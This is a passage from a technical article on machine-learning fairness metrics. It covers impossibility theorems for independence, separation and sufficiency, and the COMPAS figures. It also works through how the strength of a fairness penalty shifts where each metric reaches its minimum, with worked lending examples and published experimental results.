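Subtracting gives b₁ − b₀ = (b₁ − b₀)(m₊ − m₋), so m₊ − m₋ must be 1. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so m₊ = 1 and m₋ = 0. The score must therefore determine everyone's label. The decisions of a classifier that is always right determine the label, and so do those of one that is always wrong, because reversing them gives the correct labels.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove all three results with these exceptions. Barocas and colleagues had proved the conflicts earlier, but for separation and sufficiency they assumed that every combination of group, label and score can occur, which excludes perfect prediction.

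The table gives the violations in nats for three extreme classifiers on Adult.

| Classifier | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same decision | 0 | 0 | 0.0245 |
| Always right | 0.0245 | 0 | 0 |
| Says yes to all men and no to all women | 0.637 | 0.612 | 0 |

The last classifier satisfies sufficiency only because its decision reveals the person's sex, so the label can't add any information about it. It approves no women, so there is no precision for women to compare with that for men. A developer who looks only at I(Y; A | R) could mistake complete segregation by sex for fairness.

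### The theorems behind the COMPAS dispute

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a closely related result for risk scores. They require calibration within each group, which is slightly stronger than sufficiency. In place of separation, they require only that both groups have the same average score among people with positive labels, and the same average score among people with negative labels. They call these two conditions "balance", which is unrelated to Hertweck and Räz's term. All the conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or perfect prediction is possible. The proof above covers their case because it uses only averages, and f(R) = R for a calibrated score.

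Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a version for decisions. If b is a group's base rate, its rates must satisfy

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must generally differ. They can be equal without perfect prediction, however. Suppose the lender approves half of the people who would repay in each group and nobody who would default. Precision is then 100% in both groups, and both error rates are equal across groups. But 30 of the 70 people refused in group 1 would have repaid (43%), compared with 20 of 80 in group 0 (25%). Sufficiency still fails because it requires these proportions to be equal too.

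The COMPAS figures fit Chouldechova's equation closely. Of the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in the data, 51% and 39% respectively reoffended. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's account of its methods, gives figures of 63% and 59% that correspond to precision, the measure the company defended. ProPublica's true positive rates were 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants. With these inputs, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, compared with the 45% and 23% that ProPublica criticised. Equalising precision at 61% and the true positive rate at 62% would still have left false positive rates of 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants.

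In nats, the rounded rates give violations of about 0.029 for independence, 0.023 for separation and 0.001 for sufficiency, with I(Y; A) at 0.007. So COMPAS nearly satisfied sufficiency but was far from satisfying separation. The exact figures are uncertain because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes precision but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

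### How nearly all three can hold

The impossibility results above concern exact equality, but few developers need a gap of exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. However, that theorem doesn't establish whether a tolerance of, for example, 5 percentage points is achievable.

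Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that it often is. They first consider equal false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If two groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs by the base-rate gap times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. With a tolerance of γ on each of the three gaps and a base-rate gap of δ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that are allowed is

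4γ/δ − 4γ²/δ²

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.20, that is 75%. But this is a weak form of compatibility, because equal accuracy isn't one of the three criteria and is easy to satisfy.

Replacing accuracy with precision makes the problem harder, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it. Instead, they divided each rate into steps of 0.01 and had a computer count the combinations that satisfy the constraints. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, many combinations remained for base-rate gaps below 0.20. A real model may not be able to achieve a combination that the arithmetic allows.

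Their tests on five real datasets have a similar limitation. For each task, a solver searched for a set of people whose selection would give nearly equal error rates and precision across groups, with an overall precision of up to 70%. The solver used everyone's true label, so its success proves that a suitable set exists, but not that a classifier could find it from the features.

Even with this advantage, the solver sometimes failed. When the task was to predict employment in New York, it found suitable sets of every size tested, whether the groups were defined by sex or by race. For a Ukrainian language exam, where the label was positive for 4.3% of girls and 10.7% of boys, it found none, although the base-rate gap was only 6.4 points. Rearranging Chouldechova's equation helps explain this:

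precision/(1 − precision) = b/(1 − b) × true positive rate/false positive rate

If a classifier has the same error rates for two groups, the odds that a positive prediction is correct are proportional to each group's base-rate odds. The boys' base-rate odds are 2.7 times the girls', so if precision is 70% for boys, it is 47% for girls. When positive labels are rare, even a small difference between base rates can make this ratio large.

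Bell and colleagues don't include independence in these tests. Adding it imposes a stricter limit, which ordinary rates are enough to show. Let s be a group's selection rate, v the share of its approved applicants who would repay, and w the share of its refused applicants who would have repaid. Then b = sv + (1 − s)w, and the base-rate gap is

b₁ − b₀ = s₁(v₁ − v₀) + (1 − s₁)(w₁ − w₀) + (s₁ − s₀)(v₀ − w₀)

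The first two terms come from violations of sufficiency and the last from the violation of independence. If every gap in s, v and w is at most t, the first two terms together can't exceed t, and the last can't exceed t(v₀ − w₀). Since v₀ − w₀ is at most 1, t must be at least half the base-rate gap. For Adult, half the gap is about 0.10, so no classifier can keep all three gaps within 0.05. Matsui Smola and Smola give a similar limit for scores, in which the gap in average scores plus the difference between the groups' average calibration errors must be at least the base-rate gap.

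The lender's base rates are 0.60 and 0.40. The next table compares the original decisions with two invented alternatives. In plan B, the lender approves 42 repayers and 8 defaulters in group 1, and 30 repayers and 15 defaulters in group 0. In plan C, it approves 44 repayers and 11 defaulters in group 1, and 27 and 14 in group 0. Each gap is group 1's rate minus group 0's.

| | Original | Plan B | Plan C |
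|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate gap | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Precision gap | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gap in correct denials | −0.05 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74.5% | 73% |
| Independence (nats) | 0.0291 | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |
| Separation (nats) | 0.0150 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| Sufficiency (nats) | 0.0060 | 0.0205 | 0.0118 |

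Plan B nearly satisfies independence and separation, so almost all of I(Y; A) appears in the sufficiency term. Plan C divides it between the independence and sufficiency terms. Its largest gap, 0.14, is about as small as possible at that level of predictive power. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on the convention, since it is within the limit of 0.2 that Monnier and colleagues mention but above a limit of 0.05. Both plans require the lender's data to be good enough to identify these applicants.

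Independence and separation are easier to combine approximately than the exact theorem suggests. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (selection-rate gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

The left side is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a constant one. If both gaps on the right are 0.05, the limit is 0.50 on Adult, where the base-rate gap is 0.199, and 0.76 on COMPAS, where it is 0.132. For white and non-white respondents in Californian income data, the base-rate gap is 0.086, so the limit is above 1 and excludes no classifier. Plan B reaches the limit of 0.50 exactly in group 1. By a related bound, a classifier on Adult with 85% accuracy and exactly equal error rates across groups must have a selection-rate gap of at least about 0.07, well below the 0.20 of a perfect classifier.

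How closely a score can satisfy both separation and calibration depends on how well the label can be predicted. If a calibrated score's group averages differ by at most 0.05, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative labels, its average distance from the true label in each group is at most 0.05 divided by the base-rate gap. On Adult, this bound is 0.25. Giving every man a score of 0.30 would be calibrated, but the average distance would be 0.42, so a developer needs a fairly informative model to come this close to satisfying both criteria.

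Training won't necessarily find a good compromise. Hertweck and Räz improved independence and separation together, but Hamman and Dutta's results show what can go wrong when a developer penalises violations of all the criteria at once. They trained neural networks on the Adult dataset with penalties for different criteria. The figures below are converted to nats.

| Penalty on | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
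|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Separation | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Sufficiency | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| All three | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.026 |

A classifier trained with all three penalties has the same violations as a constant classifier. Its sufficiency violation is twice as large as that of a classifier trained with the sufficiency penalty alone, even though both were penalized for violating sufficiency.

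## Why the metrics reach their minima at different strengths

In a typical sweep, the developer penalises one criterion and checks several metrics at each strength. As the strength increases, only the penalty and the prediction loss are each certain to move in one direction, while other metrics can fall, rise or change direction.

### What a stronger penalty guarantees

Let L be the prediction loss and P the penalty, and take two strengths, λ and a larger one, λ′. Write L(λ) and P(λ) for the values at the classifier that minimises L + λP on the training data, and likewise for λ′. Each classifier is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

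L(λ) + λP(λ) ≤ L(λ′) + λP(λ′)

L(λ′) + λ′P(λ′) ≤ L(λ) + λ′P(λ)

Adding the inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

(λ′ − λ)(P(λ′) − P(λ)) ≤ 0

Since λ′ is larger than λ, P(λ′) can't exceed P(λ), so the penalty never rises. The first inequality then gives L(λ) ≤ L(λ′) + λ(P(λ′) − P(λ)) ≤ L(λ′), so the loss never falls.

The proof doesn't depend on convexity or the kind of model. *Optimization for Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) uses it outside fairness, for a penalty that pulls separate models towards their average. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (2020) has a matching result for regression, where unfairness falls and error rises as the limit on unfairness tightens.

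A similar comparison limits how much dependence can remain. Giving everyone the overall base rate as their score makes the mutual information zero and the average cross-entropy loss H(Y). The best classifier at strength λ can't have a higher total of loss plus λ times the penalty, so P(λ) is at most H(Y)/λ, ignoring any L2 term. On the Adult dataset, H(Y) is 0.547 nats, so at λ = 100 the penalty can't exceed 0.0055 nats.

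These guarantees cover only the quantities in the objective. With a mutual information penalty, those are the cross-entropy loss and the soft mutual information, which training computes from probabilities. The guarantees don't cover accuracy, the gap in actual decisions, true positive rates or precision.

The guarantees also don't extend to new data. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) trained models on COMPAS with a penalty based on distance covariance, another measure of dependence. On validation data, the penalised quantity didn't fall steadily between λ = 20 and λ = 80, although two other measures of unfairness did. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) found something similar for a method that compresses many measurements into a few. It measures unfairness by how badly the compression serves the worst-off group. Over 30 random splits of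 the data, a penalty strength of 0.4 reduced unfairness on test data by a median of 24.9%, compared with 23.3% for minimising unfairness alone, which corresponds to an infinite strength.

### A sweep with three settings

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups. In group 1, 50 would repay, and the lender always approves 40 of them, along with 10 applicants who would default. In group 0, 20 would repay, and the lender can choose a strict, medium or lenient threshold.

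| | Strict | Medium | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in group 0 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Defaulters approved in group 0 | 8 of 80 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| False positive rate gap | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Precision gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
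| Independence (nats) | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Separation (nats) | 0.013 | 0 | 0.017 |
| Sufficiency (nats) | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

The lender picks the threshold that minimises the error rate plus λ times the mutual information between decision and group. Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one raises the error rate by 0.02 and removes 0.034 nats of mutual information, which is worthwhile once λ is above about 0.6. Moving from medium to lenient raises the error rate by another 0.07 and removes only 0.017 nats, so λ must be above about 4.2 before the lender makes that change.

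As λ rises, the error grows and the mutual information shrinks, as the proof shows they must. The other metrics are best in different ranges of λ. Demographic parity is best above 4.2, equalized odds and equal opportunity between 0.6 and 4.2, and equal precision below 0.6.

Precision in group 0 falls from 60% to 50% and then to 36% because the lender is accepting weaker applicants at each step. Of the 12 extra people approved at the medium threshold, 4 would repay, and of the next 18, only 2 would. Precision in group 1 stays at 80%.

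### Different conditioning

A group's selection rate is an average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by its base rate. Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, with subscripts for the groups. The selection-rate gap is then

b₁(t₁ − t₀) + (1 − b₁)(f₁ − f₀) + (b₁ − b₀)(t₀ − f₀)

The first two terms measure unequal treatment of people with the same label. The last term comes from the difference in base rates and remains even if error rates are equal. At the medium threshold, it accounts for the whole gap, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. To remove it, the lender has to treat people with the same label differently, in favour of group 0.

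Precision conditions on the decision instead of the label, and the identity linking the three criteria limits how it can change. Between the medium and lenient thresholds, the independence violation falls by 0.017 nats and the separation violation rises by 0.017 nats, so the sufficiency violation must rise by 0.034 nats.

The experiments by Hertweck and Räz are consistent with the first part of this path. On Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, penalising violations of independence also improved separation, and vice versa. Separation and sufficiency generally didn't improve together. In the lender's case, too, independence and separation both improve up to the medium threshold, beyond which a stronger penalty improves one and worsens the other.

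### Gaps that change sign

As the penalty gets stronger, the true positive rate gap goes from 0.20 to 0 and then to −0.10, where the disadvantage has moved to the other group. Most reports give the gap's absolute value, which falls and then rises, making this shift look like a failure to reduce unfairness.

The formula for the selection-rate gap shows when this has to happen. If the gap is zero, then

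b₁(t₁ − t₀) + (1 − b₁)(f₁ − f₀) = −(b₁ − b₀)(t₀ − f₀)

The right-hand side is negative whenever group 1 has the higher base rate and the classifier does better than chance in group 0, so at least one of the two error-rate gaps must be negative. If both gaps favour group 1 without a penalty, at least one must change sign by the time the classifier reaches parity.

A mutual information penalty is lowest when the groups' average scores match, so it doesn't normally push the difference between them past zero. Some other penalties do, such as one that Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) study in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, which is proportional to the signed covariance between group and raw score. A negative covariance lowers the objective further, so training keeps reducing the covariance after the groups are equal.

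For a logistic model that can fit any pattern, they derive each person's best score under this penalty:

(probability of a positive label) − λ × (probability of being in group 1 − group 1's share of the population)

If the groups are equal in size, an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying and features that suggest a 90% chance of being in group 1 gets a score of 0.6 − 0.4λ, which reaches zero at λ = 1.5. Beyond that, no best score exists, because lowering the applicant's log-odds always improves the objective. In one simulation, the limit for the whole population was λ = 1.18, and the error rose steeply above it. A mutual information penalty can't make the objective improve without limit, because it is never negative.

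Song and colleagues also tested an equal-opportunity version on 150,000 consumer credit records. The label was serious delinquency, and the groups were people under 25 and everyone else. With a support vector machine, whose loss is zero for cases safely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the absolute gap in true positive rates fell from 0.127 without a penalty to 0.0015 at λ = 0.9, then rose to 0.489 at λ = 2. They explain that the loss can counteract the penalty only up to a fixed limit, while the penalty's effect grows with λ. Past that limit, the younger group's scores keep rising.

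Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, use the sign change to find a λ at which the selection-rate gap is zero. They prove that with a convex signed penalty and a squared penalty on the weights, the gap changes continuously with λ, under some technical conditions. If the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, it must therefore be zero somewhere between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates that point. The mutual information penalty isn't convex, so their theorem doesn't apply to it.

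### Nearly constant classifiers

As the classifiers in a sweep come closer to refusing everyone, the gaps between groups in selection rates and error rates shrink, even if most of the few remaining approvals go to one group. The ratios between the groups' rates can get worse at the same time. Suppose selection rates in two equal groups fall from 20% and 12% to 2% and 0.5%. The gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.015 and the mutual information falls from 0.0060 to 0.0024 nats, but the ratio worsens from 0.60 to 0.25.

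Ratios also become unstable when approvals are rare. If a lender approves three of 1,000 people in one group and one of 1,000 in the other, the ratio of approval rates is 0.33. One more approval in the second group doubles the ratio to 0.67 but changes the difference between the rates by only 0.001. Precision is just as unstable, since it can only be 0% or 100% with one approval and is undefined with none.

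Penalised models sometimes collapse like this. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, trained a model to predict defaults on small-business loans. With a very strong penalty on the difference between groups' average outputs, the model predicted the same class for every business and satisfied all the fairness limits. They also trained five kinds of network to detect smiles in photographs, with a limit of 0.001 on the difference in average outputs. The penalised networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 81 to 92% for networks with the limit built in or applied to their outputs afterwards.

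A strong penalty doesn't have to produce a constant classifier. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) considers a lender that maximises its benefit minus a fairness penalty with weight λ. It shows that as λ grows, the lender's policy approaches the best one with equal selection rates if the penalty is on differences in selection rates, and the best one with equal true positive rates if the penalty is on differences in true positive rates.

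Whether a classifier can be both fair and useful also depends on the model. Lohaus and colleagues report that on the Adult dataset, every method that achieved demographic parity produced a classifier close to the constant one, which gives everyone the same prediction. This outcome isn't inevitable, because the network that Liu and colleagues trained with a mutual information penalty nearly closed the demographic parity gap on Adult, with accuracy well above the 76% that comes from predicting low income for everyone.

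### Averages and the worst case

With more than two groups, mutual information is an average weighted by group size, but many audits report the largest gap between any two groups. Suppose two groups each make up 49% of the population and a third makes up 2%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, first large group | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Selection rate, second large group | 0.40 | 0.45 |
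| Selection rate, small group | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
| Largest gap between two groups | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Mutual information falls by two thirds while the largest gap doubles. This can happen when all the groups share one set of weights. Changing a weight to bring the large groups' scores closer together also changes the small group's scores, which have little effect on the penalty. The largest gap can also change direction abruptly as the penalty strength increases, because a different pair of groups now has the largest gap.

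Combining error rates raises the same problem even when there are only two groups. Suppose that, in a sweep over λ, the true positive rate gap is 0.20 − 0.10λ and the false positive rate gap is 0.10 − 0.10λ. Equal opportunity holds at λ = 2 and predictive equality at λ = 1. The larger of the two absolute gaps is lowest at λ = 1.5, where both are 0.05. The average of the absolute gaps is 0.05 everywhere from λ = 1 to λ = 2, so no single strength minimizes it.

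### Thresholds, plateaus and jumps

A decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so metrics based on decisions can stay constant over a range of λ and then jump. For the lender with three settings, every λ between 0.6 and 4.2 gives the same decisions, so the separation violation is at its minimum throughout that range.

In *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, Finocchiaro (2023) studies when a penalty changes which decisions are best. Minimising a loss gives a rule that turns a person's probabilities into a decision. For instance, minimising the share of wrong decisions means approving anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Finocchiaro calls such a rule a property and says the loss elicits it.

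The main theorem assumes a finite set of possible decisions and some technical conditions. Under these assumptions, adding a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged in every possible population only if minimising the penalty alone would lead to the same rule, or if the penalty is the same for all decisions.

The selection-rate gap and mutual information meet neither condition, because approving everyone makes both zero, however unlikely people are to repay. A penalty on the average loss within each group does meet the first condition, because giving each person the most accurate decision minimises it. Such a penalty can still help when a model is too simple to do that for everyone.

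Even a penalty that changes decisions in some populations may not change them in a particular one. Finocchiaro works through the case of two applicants, one from each group. Suppose one has a 70% chance of repaying and the other has a 40% chance. Without a penalty, the lender approves only the first, and the selection-rate gap is 1. Approving both would raise the expected share of wrong decisions by 0.10, and refusing both would raise it by 0.20. With an objective of error plus λ times the gap, nothing changes until λ reaches 0.10. The lender then approves both, the gap drops to zero, and a stronger penalty has no further effect. (With mutual information as the penalty, the switch comes at λ = 0.14, because two different decisions carry ln 2 = 0.693 nats.)

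A small difference in the second applicant's chance of repaying can determine whether the lender approves both applicants or refuses both. Approving both is the cheaper way to remove the selection-rate gap if that chance is 31%, but refusing both is cheaper if it is 29%. The gap is zero whether both applicants get loans or neither does.

If a lender would have approved both applicants anyway, a penalty on the selection-rate gap changes nothing at any strength. Finocchiaro uses this to explain why results on German lending data stayed flat as the penalty's strength varied. Among applicants aged 25 or over, 73% had a positive label, compared with 58% of younger ones, so the best decision for an average member of either group is approval. Finocchiaro acknowledges that this explanation is only partial, because a model scores individuals, and some people in both groups have less than a 50% chance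 of a positive label, so approval rates could still differ.

A sweep can also be flat because the penalty barely affects decisions. Lohaus and colleagues tested a limit on the covariance between group and raw score. A few extreme scores can bring this covariance close to zero, and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, even though doing so can change who gets approved and therefore the true gap. With flexible models trained on 1,000 Adult records, tightening the limit did not change the true gap.

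### Training runs that miss the minimum

The proof at the start of this section compares exact minimisers, but training can stop at a local minimum, and then even the penalised quantity, mutual information, can rise with λ. Suppose training at λ = 1 gives a loss of 0.40 and mutual information of 0.010, and training at λ = 2 gives 0.39 and 0.014. By the proof, these classifiers can't both be exact minimisers. The first isn't, because at λ = 1 its objective is 0.410 and the second classifier's is 0.404.

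A developer can make this check for every pair of classifiers in a sweep without further training. A classifier that scores worse than another on its own training objective isn't the best one for its penalty strength. Its metrics may depend more on where training happened to stop than on λ. Passing the check doesn't prove that training found the minimum, since every run could have missed it.

Exact minimisation wouldn't guarantee smooth curves either. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) assumes a strongly convex prediction loss, one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. From this it derives a limit on how far a fairness penalty can move the model's parameters from their unpenalised values. The limit grows with λ, but the paper explicitly doesn't claim that the solution changes continuously. Two quite different classifiers can tie for the lowest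 penalised loss at one value of λ, and a slightly larger λ then makes the sweep jump from one to the other.

### Noise around the lowest point

A metric measured on a finite sample has random error, which shifts the penalty strength λ at which the metric seems lowest. For a gap that crosses zero, the shift is roughly the error in the gap divided by how fast the gap changes with λ. An error of 0.02 moves the apparent best strength by 0.2 if the gap falls by 0.10 per unit of λ, and by 2 if the gap falls by only 0.01 per unit.

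The credit data of Song and colleagues are a good example because the younger group is so small. About 10,000 of the 150,000 people were seriously delinquent, and only 217 of those (about 2.2%) were under 25. A single person changes that group's true positive rate by 0.0046, three times the gap of 0.0015 at λ = 0.9. If the group's true positive rate is around 36%, which is the overall rate without a penalty, its standard error is about 0.033. The gap fell by about 0.14 per unit of λ on average, so another sample of the same size could easily put the best strength 0.2 higher or lower. The general U shape is much too large to be noise, but the second decimal place of the best λ isn't meaningful.

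A flat curve may have no real minimum. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) tested a range of penalty strengths with five random seeds and found that none reduced disparity below the baseline. The researchers decided in advance to count only improvements of at least 0.05, which protects against mistaking the lowest of several random values for a success.

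A penalty strength chosen on one part of the data can also lead to large fairness violations on another. Troxell and colleagues chose the smallest λ that met their fairness limits in validation, then tested the models on new data from 32 synthetic datasets. With batches of 2,000, they report 11 violations. The gap was at least seven times the limit in seven of these, and more than 15 times the limit in four.

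### When the minima coincide

Equal base rates remove the main source of conflict. I(Y; A) is then zero, so the separation violation equals the sum of the independence and sufficiency violations. If a classifier in the sweep satisfies separation exactly, the other two violations are also zero, and all three metrics reach their minima at that penalty strength.

Equal selection rates don't imply separation, even when base rates are equal. If both groups have a base rate of 0.5, the selection-rate gap is the average of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap. Gaps of 0.20 and −0.20 therefore cancel, so selection rates are equal but separation fails. If one group's true and false positive rates are both at least as high as the other's throughout the sweep, the gaps can't cancel, and the selection-rate gap is zero only when both of them are zero.

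*Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses a similar condition. It states that if one group has both a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, smooth versions of equalized odds and demographic parity have equivalent effects on how training examples influence the model. But their minima need not coincide when base rates differ. At the lender's strict threshold, group 1 has the higher value of both rates, and both criteria favour a more lenient threshold for group 0. Equalized odds is satisfied at the medium threshold, where demographic parity still has a gap of 0.18.

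Minima also coincide when one metric is an increasing function of the other across the sweep. For example, dividing mutual information by H(A) doesn't change where its minimum falls. The minima also coincide when a lender makes the same total number of loans to the same two groups of applicants at every penalty strength. As long as the same group has the higher selection rate, a larger gap in selection rates means more mutual information between decision and group, so both are lowest at the same strength. If the number of loans changes with λ, a larger gap may not mean more mutual information.

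Many metrics also reach their minima at the same strength if the sweep ends with a constant classifier, because every gap in selection rates and error rates is then zero. This agreement has little value, since the classifier gives every applicant the same prediction. Sufficiency is an exception, because its violation then equals I(Y; A).

In practice, the minima may be so close that the difference doesn't matter. When separation holds exactly, the remaining selection-rate gap is the base-rate gap times (t − f). For a classifier with t − f = 0.5, the remaining gap is about 0.10 between men and women on Adult, but about 0.04 between white and non-white respondents in the Californian income data. A developer who accepts selection-rate gaps of up to 0.05 could therefore satisfy both criteria on the Californian data but not on Adult.

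## What experiments found when the strength was varied

In published experiments, strengthening the penalty usually reduces both mutual information and the gap in selection rates. Equal opportunity often improves too, but sufficiency usually doesn't. Many of these experiments report only two or three metrics.

### The Prejudice Remover on Adult

Kamishima and colleagues tested the Prejudice Remover in 2012 on 16,281 Adult records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, with each fifth used as the test set once, and averaged the results. The first column below shows the results for ordinary logistic regression.

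| | No penalty | λ = 5 | λ = 15 | λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Selection-rate gap | 0.189 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Normalised mutual information with sex | 0.052 | 0.042 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Normalised mutual information with the true label | 0.267 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.046 |
| Information about sex per unit of information about the label | 0.210 | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.394 |
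| Distance between predicted and actual outcomes | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.212 | 0.191 |

The selection-rate gap and the normalised mutual information are both lowest at λ = 30. The fifth row is the ratio of what the decisions reveal about sex to what they reveal about income, which Kamishima and colleagues use to measure the efficiency of the trade-off. The ratio is best at λ = 15 and worst at λ = 30. The last row shows the difference between the predicted and actual shares of high- and low-earning men and women, which is smallest with no penalty.

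Between λ = 15 and λ = 30, the selection-rate gap falls by 80% but the normalised mutual information by only 29%. Kamishima and colleagues don't print the selection rates for each sex, but a simple guess reproduces most of the last column. Suppose that at λ = 30 the classifier selects 1% of men and no women. Women make up a third of the records, so the overall selection rate is 0.0067, and

H(Ŷ) = 0.0400

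H(Ŷ | A) = (2/3) × 0.0560 = 0.0373

I(Ŷ; A) = 0.0400 − 0.0373 = 0.0027 nats

The entropy of sex is 0.6365, so the normalised value is 0.0027 / √(0.0400 × 0.6365) = 0.017, the same as in the table. If nine in ten of the selected men have high incomes, accuracy is 0.769, the normalised information about the label is 0.045 and the ratio in the fifth row is 0.41, all close to the printed figures.

This is an inference, and the last row of the table doesn't fit it. A classifier that selects 1% of men and no women would have a distance of about 0.31, well above the printed 0.191. The same kind of guess works at λ = 15, where selecting 6% of men and 1% of women gives a distance of 0.21. Averaging over five folds could explain the mismatch, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in an average, while mutual information is never negative and so can't cancel. Suppose the classifier selects 5.5%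 of people in every fold, with a gap of five points that favours men in three folds and women in two. The average gap is again 0.010, the normalised mutual information is about 0.016 and the distance is about 0.20.

Under either interpretation, a gap of 0.010 makes the classifier look fairer than it is. An accuracy of 0.769 is also barely above the 0.76 that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class.

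On these data, the older method by Calders and Verwer had a selection-rate gap of −0.002 and an accuracy of 0.813, so it was both fairer and more accurate than the Prejudice Remover at λ = 15.

### Penalising one criterion and measuring the others

Hertweck and Räz penalised each of the three criteria in turn and measured all three each time. They trained logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and 1,000 German credit records. The sensitive attribute was race in the first two datasets and sex in the third. They varied the penalty strength from 0 to 100 and found that values up to 190 made no notable difference. They present the results as curves, so this section reports the direction of each effect but not its size.

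| Penalty on | Effect on independence | Effect on separation | Effect on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Improved on all three datasets | Improved | Not among the reported comparisons |
| Separation | Improved | Improved on COMPAS and German credit, and on Adult only at low strengths | Mixed or worse |
| Sufficiency | Not among the reported comparisons | Improved only on German credit | Improved slightly, and on Adult only at low strengths |

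The result for separation on Adult is odd because, with exact minimisation, the penalised quantity can't rise on the training data as the penalty gets stronger. Either the optimiser stopped at a local minimum, or the improvement in training didn't carry over to the test folds. For sufficiency, a third possibility is that the normalised violation rose while the raw one fell, because Hertweck and Räz divide the violation by H(A | R), which changes with the classifier.

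The experiments also tested whether separation and sufficiency could be improved together through the two terms that the criteria share. Rewarding information about the label did almost nothing, probably because the prediction loss already rewards it. Penalising "balance", the information about the label within each group, lowered balance but also made the predictions much less informative. Neither change gave a stable improvement in either criterion.

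The one case where a sufficiency penalty helped separation is weak evidence, because the German credit dataset is so small that the curve could easily slope downwards by chance. For *FFB*, a large benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained unpenalised networks on this dataset ten times with different splits. With sex as the attribute, the selection-rate gap was 7.4 percentage points (standard deviation 4.4) and the equalized odds gap was 14.5 (standard deviation 11.6).

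Monnier and colleagues ran three sweeps on Adult with the MIFair penalty, using eight groups and averaging five runs at each strength. The first sweep targeted independence, the second equal opportunity and the third equal accuracy. In each sweep, the penalised quantity fell sharply and the matching gaps between pairs of groups shrank.

The penalty strength λ needed to bring all 28 pairs of groups within 0.2 of each other differed greatly between metrics. Selection rates required a λ of about 0.16. True positive rates required about 13, even in the sweep that penalised equal opportunity directly. Accuracy was within 0.2 for every pair with no penalty. Monnier and colleagues attribute the weaker results for equal opportunity to scarce data. Only about a quarter of the people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, and very few of those belong to the smaller non-white groups.

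In the third sweep, which penalised accuracy differences, those differences converged to zero as λ rose. The gaps in selection rates improved only slightly, far less than in the first sweep, and equal opportunity got substantially worse. A developer who tracked only the penalised metric would have seen steady progress at every strength and missed the decline in equal opportunity.

The loss of accuracy also depended on how accuracy was calculated. In the first sweep, overall accuracy fell faster than the average of the eight groups' accuracies, which gives each group equal weight.

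Liu and colleagues found that the effect of one fairness criterion on another can depend on which is penalised. They trained networks to predict income from recent American census data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Penalty on | Selection-rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Selection-rate gap | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| True positive rate gap | 6.3 | 0.5 |

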